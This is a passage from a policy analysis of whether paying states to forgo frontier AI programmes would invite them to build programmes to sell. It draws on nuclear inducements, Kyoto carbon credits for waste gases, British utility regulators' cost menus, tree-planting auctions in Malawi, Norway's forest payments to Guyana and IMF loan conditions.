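Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Inducements*, argues that the United States should offer its allies political, economic and military benefits earlier, before they have anything to dismantle. He wants them to forgo plants that enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, which are legal under the Non-Proliferation Treaty but can produce material for a bomb. The United Arab Emirates and Taiwan gave up the right to build such plants in agreements with the United States, but Vietnam, Jordan, South Korea and Saudi Arabia were unwilling to. Refusing to sell allies the technology works less well when they can turn to French, Russian or, eventually, Chinese suppliers, and sanctions against them are painful. Volpe expects benefits to work only at the earliest stage of development. He thinks they could still succeed with Saudi Arabia or Jordan, but probably not with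 the mature programmes of Japan or South Korea.

Early payment also weakens the incentive to build, because a state gets paid without building. In the menu example, a state that could start a weak programme for 25 and then accept 30 to stop it would make a profit of 5. The buyer could instead pay it 5 not to start.

Volpe considers the risk of moral hazard high. A state that would never have built a plant can express interest in one and ask for the same benefits, and inspectors can't help because there is nothing to inspect. At 5 per claimant instead of 30 per programme, paying early is cheaper only if more than one claimant in six would have built a plant. Volpe also expects strong opposition from the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, if the United States insists on legally binding pledges. States asked to forgo frontier AI permanently might object for similar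 reasons, especially if the buyer kept its own.

### Factories that made more waste gas

The clearest evidence that payments can create what they are meant to remove comes from carbon markets. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, schemes such as Joint Implementation let countries earn tradable credits from projects that cut emissions. Some projects destroyed HFC-23, a waste gas from making a refrigerant, or SF₆, a gas used in electrical equipment. Destroying a tonne of HFC-23 counted as cutting 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and a tonne of SF₆ as cutting 23,900, so small amounts earned many credits.

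Two Russian sites produced both gases. *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) reports that the first two projects there initially calculated their credits under rules designed to stop plants from profiting by making extra waste. In June 2011 the projects dropped these safeguards, backdating the change to January 2010. At the time, credits sold for more than €10, far more than it cost to destroy the gas. Waste of both gases rose abruptly to unprecedented levels, mostly because the plants made more waste for each tonne of product. A third project, which never had such safeguards, also reported much more waste than in the past. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reported that waste SF₆ at one site had risen from 2 per cent of useful output before the plant could earn credits to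 16.9 per cent.

Kollmuss and colleagues put the excess at 28 to 33 million credits, or 66 to 79 per cent of those that the plants earned without safeguards. Some of the extra gas may have been reported but never produced, though buyers of the credits overpaid either way. Two of the projects claimed to prevent 93 to 199 tonnes of SF₆ a year, although Russia's official inventory showed national emissions of 28 to 53 tonnes a year before the projects started.

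Adverse selection doesn't explain this. Kollmuss and colleagues judge that about three-quarters of all Joint Implementation credits probably rewarded no additional cuts, often because the projects would have gone ahead anyway. But plants have no financial reason to burn waste gas unless somebody pays them, so these projects would not have gone ahead without the credits, and they still produced too many.

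The evidence from developing countries, which had a separate scheme, is more mixed. Schneider's *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (2011) found that refrigerant plants there produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they couldn't claim credits. A later study, described in Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*, found that some plants had raised output between 2001 and 2004, the years that set their baselines. Other plants received too few credits, so the over-crediting and under-crediting may have cancelled out.

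### Paying only for old capability

One reply to the objection is to pay only for capability that existed before anyone expected payment. The Russian case supports this, since waste jumped at the first two projects after the safeguards were removed. It also shows how a baseline can fail. The original documents for those projects stated that the plants had already destroyed some of their HFC-23, while the revised ones stated that they had destroyed none. A different auditing firm approved each version. According to Scientific American, only 3 per cent of the scheme's credits came from projects with international oversight.

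For AI, the buyer would need a dated record of each state's chips, models and research staff. The record would have to predate any reason for states to inflate it, and researchers have been publishing proposals with inducements since 2023. But if computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a record two years old would cover only a sixteenth of a typical state's current computing power. A payment based on that record would be too small to persuade the state to stop everything.

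The buyer could instead fix each state's share of the total at the old date and let all payments rise with the world's stock of chips. A small state's own purchases would barely change its payment. A state with 40 per cent of the world's chips could still raise its payment by 40 per cent by doubling its stock, so the formula should count only chips in other countries. Two leading powers could then raise each other's payments by adding chips at the same time, though each would have to pay for its own.

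A cut-off date also leaves out states that become strong after it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers only states that exploded a device before 1 January 1967. India, Pakistan and North Korea tested weapons later. A state that built a strong AI programme after the cut-off would have no reason to stop unless the buyer made an exception, which would give the next state a reason to build.

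### Limiting the budget or accepting the cost

A cap on total spending protects the buyer's budget, but the deal can still fail. Suppose a fund of 300 pays 60 each to five strong states whose reservation values are above 50. If a new weak programme qualifies and the fund divides the money equally, each state gets 50, so the strong states leave and only the weak one stays. A closed list of recipients would prevent this, but only if the buyer refused to pay even a dangerous newcomer. The faster AI capability grows, the sooner such a newcomer might appear.

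The buyer can reasonably accept some created programmes if they are few and harmless. Under the two-type menu, it gains an average of 15 from each state that already had a programme and pays 30 to each newcomer that built one only to sell it. One newcomer for every two existing programmes would cancel the buyer's gain. Many more countries could start a small AI programme than have a serious one now, so this ratio might not be hard to reach.

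An AI programme started to earn payment for stopping is also harder to make harmless than waste gas produced for the same reason. Burning the extra gas leaves little behind, but a state that trains a frontier model and then agrees to stop still has its staff, its methods and perhaps copies of the model. It would be safer to accept the creation of new programmes in states far from the frontier than in states close to it.

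Whether anyone builds in order to be paid also depends on the gap between the payment and the cost of producing what the buyer pays for. That gap was large for waste gas. It is hard to measure for a share of an AI programme, but computing power has a market price. In the table's last offer, the buyer pays 60 for 100 units and nothing for less. A weak state with 20 units could buy another 80 and sell all 100. It would give up the 20 that its own units are worth to it, so it would profit only if the extra units cost less than 40 a year, or 0.5 each. If the price of chips falls below that, the buyer has to cut its payment, or it will be paying states to stockpile the chips it wants them to give up.

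## Have menus and self-selection worked where they were tried?

Two British utility regulators offered companies menus much like those in the earlier sections, and both have since dropped them. The companies that run the electricity grid, gas pipes and water mains are monopolies, so every few years a regulator decides how much each may charge. The regulator has to estimate what an efficient company would spend, but the company knows this better and gains by forecasting high. Ofgem, the energy regulator, offered a menu in its 2004 price control for electricity distributors. Ofwat, the water regulator, followed in 2009.

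### A menu that rewarded accurate forecasts

Under Ofgem's menu, a company submitted a spending forecast, which Ofgem compared with its own estimate. The ratio of the two determined the company's spending allowance, its incentive rate (the share of any saving it kept and of any overspending it bore) and a fixed payment. Ofgem's *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018) reproduces a menu it used for transmission networks. The table shows what that menu offered a company that later spent 120, when Ofgem's estimate was 100.

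| Company's forecast | Spending allowance | Incentive rate | Fixed payment | Result if it spends 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50% | 2.50 | −7.50 |
| 110 | 102.5 | 47.5% | 1.19 | −7.13 |
| 120 | 105 | 45% | −0.25 | −7.00 |
| 130 | 107.5 | 42.5% | −1.81 | −7.13 |
| 140 | 110 | 40% | −3.50 | −7.50 |

The company does best by forecasting 120, the amount it will actually spend. It then overspends its allowance by 15, bears 45 per cent of the overspend, and pays a penalty of 0.25. As with Rogerson's pair of contracts, companies that expect low costs choose to keep more of their savings, while those that expect high costs choose to share more of them, though here they must accept a worse fixed payment to do so. Ofgem set the fixed payments so that every company would prefer the column that matched its true forecast.

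### Why forecasts stayed high

More than halfway through the price controls that began in 2013, Ofgem nevertheless found that companies' forecasts were higher than the totals they by then expected to spend. The gap ranged from 1 to 23 per cent across the groups it charted. Ofgem accepted that some of the gap could be real savings, but suspected that companies had also inflated their forecasts.

The menu's figures may explain why. A forecast that is off by 10 costs the company only 0.13, and one that is off by 20 costs it 0.5, but each extra point on Ofgem's estimate is worth about 0.5 to the company. If Ofgem raised its estimate by just one-twentieth of a point for each point the company added to its forecast, a company that expected to spend 100 would do best to forecast about 110.

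Ofgem's *RIIO-2 Sector Specific Methodology* (2019) ended the menu for transmission and gas distribution. The menu works only if the regulator's view of costs is independent of the company's, and Ofgem concluded that in these sectors its own view was not independent. It also called the menu complex and often misunderstood. Some companies replied that the menu would have worked better if Ofgem had published the details before they submitted their forecasts, but Ofgem did not think this would have solved the problem.

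A steeper menu would have punished exaggeration more. When Ofgem's estimate was £100 million, a gas distributor that forecast £105 million and spent £85 million earned only £0.3 million less than if it had forecast accurately. Ofgem considered a version that raised this loss to £2 million. But that version could have severely penalised a distributor for a small difference between its forecast and Ofgem's, even if Ofgem's was the wrong one.

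Under the replacement, companies no longer choose their incentive rate. Ofgem proposed a rate of 50 per cent for costs it could estimate confidently from independent evidence, such as past spending, competitive tenders or comparisons with other companies, and 15 per cent for the rest. Each company gets a single rate, averaged over its costs. Two companies objected that this gives the weakest incentive to save in uncertain areas, where management effort might achieve most. A company also pays a penalty of 10 per cent of any poorly justified costs that Ofgem removes from its less certain forecasts. Ofgem's *RIIO-3 Sector Specific Methodology Decision* (2024) still has a chapter on "truth telling", which includes incentives for good business plans and for spending, but no menu.

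Ofwat's menu failed for a different reason. In its 2014 review, Ofwat let companies make their final choices after it had set its own estimates, so the choices could no longer inform those estimates. The menu could still encourage companies to commit to bigger savings, but the reward for doing so was small. According to Anglian Water's *Future use of menus as part of price setting methodology* (2015), a company that cut its spending to 85 earned 7.73 if it had chosen 85 in advance and 7.50 if it had left its choice at 100. Companies left 20 of 26 choices where their business plans had put them. Eleven of the 12 companies that answered a survey rated the importance of the choice at 1 or 2 out of 5. Anglian was a regulated company arguing for the menu's abolition, but Ofwat's list also shows that only six companies changed position.

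In the same review, Ofwat also graded companies' business plans. Ten of the 12 companies rated the incentive to get a good grade, or avoid a bad one, at 4 or 5, although Ofwat had not said in advance how much a good grade would be worth. Anglian Water put this down largely to companies' fear for their reputations. For its 2019 review, Ofwat dropped the menu and set each company's share of savings and overspending by comparing the company's forecast with its own. *Ofwat and future price reviews* (2021), by the economics consultancy Oxera, reports that Ofwat then proposed sharing rates that applied regardless of plan quality. Ofwat kept grading plans, however. Oxera's *Reflections in the water* describes a later draft with four grades, in which the best plans would earn an extra 0.3 percentage points of return on equity and the worst would lose up to 0.3 points.

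Unlike Ofgem, a buyer of AI restraint would have no past spending, tenders or similar companies to check a state's claims against.

### Bidding to plant trees

Conservation programmes have tested self-selection more rigorously, because researchers could randomly assign people to different ways of choosing who gets paid. Jack (2013), in *Private Information and the Allocation of Land Use Subsidies in Malawi*, studied a contract under which landholders planted 50 trees on half an acre and were paid for each tree still alive at four visits over three years. The 433 participating households came from 23 villages.

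In one group, 228 people submitted sealed bids stating the least they would accept for the contract. The lowest bids won until the budget ran out, and every winner was offered the same price, set by the first rejected bid. An honest bid was the best one because a bid affected whether a person won but not what a winner was paid. The price was 12,000 Malawi kwacha, about $86, and 85 people won contracts. Jack offered the same price to the other 205 people. All but one accepted, and a lottery gave contracts to 91 of them.

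After three years, auction winners had about five more surviving trees each than lottery winners, or a third more. The organisation running the programme paid $8.44 per surviving tree in the auction group and $10.95 in the lottery group, mostly because the fixed costs of each contract, for training, seedlings and monitoring, were spread over more surviving trees. Low bidders evidently knew something about their own costs that also predicted how well their trees would survive. But the evidence is not strong, because a difference in survival this large, averaged over the four visits, would arise by chance about one time in ten.

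Bids were also a poor guide to the lowest price people would accept. Only 37 per cent of bidders won at 12,000 kwacha, yet nearly everyone in the other group accepted that price when simply offered it. Jack notes that standard theory can't explain the difference. An auction can still pick the right people if it ranks them correctly, but a buyer of AI restraint should be wary of treating a state's bid as the lowest payment it would accept.

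Jack also simulated choosing recipients from survey data. This could do better than the auction, given enough data on each household and on how similar households had performed. It did better relative to the auction after three years than after six months, probably because people knew more about their short-term costs than their long-term ones. For a buyer of AI restraint, this suggests that good intelligence about AI programmes might help as much as a well-designed menu, though Jack's simulation had the benefit of data on how similar households had turned out.

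The auction worked because the people who would accept the lowest payments were also those the programme most wanted. That may not be true of weak states in an AI deal. Jack similarly warns that when people are paid not to clear forest, choosing those who accept the lowest payments may change little behaviour.

### Who enrols when doing nothing qualifies

Jack and Jayachandran (2019), in *Self-selection into payments for ecosystem services programs*, illustrate this warning with invented numbers. Ten landholders join a programme that pays each of them 5 for conservation worth 10. Five of them would have conserved anyway, so the programme spends 50 to gain 50. If it had known whom to pay, it could have gained the same for 25.

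Joining a programme is also a burden, because of things like paperwork or the price of seedlings. If this burden is the same for everyone, it mainly drives away landholders who would have to change their behaviour, because they have the least to gain from the payment. The programme then achieves less for each person it pays. The burden improves the mix of participants only if it falls much more heavily on those who would have conserved anyway. On average, enrolment cost has to be more than one unit lower for each extra unit of conservation cost.

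Bureaucracy in an AI agreement would probably have the wrong effect. Like burdensome inspection, it would deter strong states more than bluffers.

Payments can work even when some of the money goes to people who would have complied without it. In a randomised trial in Uganda, published by Jayachandran and colleagues in 2017, tree cover fell by 4.2 per cent in villages where the programme offered forest owners payments and by 9.1 per cent in villages where it did not. The programme offered everyone the same terms. Because both the forest and the payments were cheap, it could afford to overpay some owners in order to reach others.

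### What Norway paid Guyana for

Payments between governments resemble an AI deal more closely, and Guyana's agreement with Norway shows how much depends on the baseline, the damage the buyer assumes would have happened without payment. In 2009 Norway promised Guyana up to $250 million by 2015 for limiting deforestation. Most of Guyana is forest, and in the previous decade the country had lost only about 0.03 per cent of that forest a year. With a baseline at that level, there would have been almost no reduction in deforestation for Norway to reward.

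The two governments instead averaged Guyana's deforestation rate with the much higher rate for developing countries, about 0.52 per cent. The version of the formula they adopted in 2011 gave a baseline of 0.275 per cent, down from an even higher one at the start. In the first year of measurement, Guyana lost about 0.06 per cent of its forest, twice its historical rate. It still received credit for avoiding more than three-quarters of the assumed loss.

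Guyana thus received money for forest it would mostly have kept anyway, much as a weak state would if a buyer priced its restraint at the average value of other states' programmes. But the agreement reduced payments once annual losses passed 0.056 per cent and stopped them at 0.1 per cent, so further clearing cost Guyana money at the rates it was likely to reach. Roopsind, Sohngen and Brandt estimated in 2019 that tree cover loss between 2010 and 2015 was 35 per cent lower than it would have been without the programme. They built the comparison from other countries, so the estimate depends on how well those countries resemble Guyana. Losses rose again after the payments ended.

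The generous baseline determined how much Norway paid, and the much lower threshold gave Guyana its reason to hold back. A buyer of AI restraint could likewise set the payment and the cutoff separately. It might pay a state more than its programme was worth but stop all payment if the state's computing power passed a limit close to its current level. The buyer would still overpay, but the state would have a real incentive to stay under the limit.

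The baseline also affects who signs up. Suppose two countries would each clear 100 square kilometres of forest, and a buyer predicts 120 for one and 80 for the other. The first can be paid for 20 square kilometres without changing anything. The second has to save 20 before it earns anything, so it may refuse. The buyer's predictions are right on average, but only the country whose clearing it overestimated is sure to join.

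Van Benthem and Kerr (2013), in *Scale and Transfers in International Emissions Offset Programs*, find that larger programmes suffer less from adverse selection, because errors about many small areas partly cancel out when one country answers for all of them. They also find that paying less per unit of claimed savings doesn't reduce the share that is spurious, but a stricter baseline generally does. The finding on scale favours paying a state for what its whole AI sector does rather than for closing particular laboratories. Errors about a whole country would remain, though, and with only a handful of strong AI programmes there would be few others to average them against.

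### Loan conditions as a sign of intent

The International Monetary Fund lends to governments in financial trouble, usually on condition that they change their economic policies. Marchesi and Thomas (1999), in *IMF Conditionality as a Screening Device*, argue that these conditions can also sort borrowers. Creditors may be willing to forgive some of a country's debt if its government will use the relief to invest and recover, but they can't tell which governments would do so. A government that would use the relief well has more to gain from it, so it is more willing to accept a demanding programme to get it.

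In a 2003 study, Marchesi found that countries that adopted an IMF programme were more likely to have their debts rescheduled afterwards. This is consistent with screening but doesn't establish it. The Paris Club, the main group of government creditors, requires an IMF programme before it reschedules debt, so programmes and rescheduling would go together even if adopting a programme revealed nothing about the country.

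Other evidence suggests that accepting conditions does not reliably identify committed governments. In a study covering 1973 to 1997, Mussa and Savastano found that about a third of IMF arrangements paid out less than half of the money first agreed. Some of those borrowers may have needed less, but others failed to meet the conditions they had accepted. A government in crisis may accept conditions to get money even if it doesn't expect to meet them.

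The terms of IMF loans also depended on politics. Dreher and Jensen reported in 2007 that governments that voted with the United States in the United Nations received fewer conditions, especially before elections. A lender that eases terms for its allies learns little from their acceptance. A coalition offering a menu for AI restraint could have the same problem if it gave its allies lighter inspections.

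### How an AI deal compares

These cases differ from an AI deal in ways that matter more than whether they used a formal menu. The judgements in the table's last row are inferences from the earlier sections.

| Case | Can the payer measure performance? | Can it compel participation? | How many similar takers? | What does an error cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British utilities | Yes, from company accounts | Largely, through licences | A few to about 18 per sector | Higher bills until the next review |
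| Tree planting in Malawi | Yes, by counting trees | No | Hundreds | A few dollars per tree |
| Norway and Guyana | Yes for forest lost, no for forest saved | No | Few, and none quite alike | Wasted aid and some lost forest |
| IMF loans | Partly | No, but borrowers have few alternatives | Dozens | Failed reforms and unpaid debts |
| Paying for AI restraint | Partly for chips, hardly for value | No | Two leaders and perhaps a handful of others | Possibly a dangerous system, which may be impossible to undo |

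Ofgem's menu was much easier to design because a monopoly has to accept the terms or appeal. Ofgem could therefore use penalties to encourage accurate forecasts, and the company in the first table loses at least 7 whatever it forecasts. A state offered such terms would refuse.

Having many similar takers allows experiments like Jack's and gives the payer independent evidence about what each taker's costs should be. Ofgem found that evidence insufficient even with several comparable companies and years of accounts. With two leading AI powers, each would be the other's only comparison, and each would have reason to distort that comparison.

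Errors were also small enough in most of these cases for the payer to learn from them. Ofgem used its menu in several price controls, found that forecasts were still too high and replaced it, though customers overpaid somewhat in the meantime. A buyer that discovers after five years that a strong state exploited its menu may not get another attempt. To learn by trial and error, it would have to start with a restraint whose failure it could survive, such as a temporary cap on a few declared data centres.
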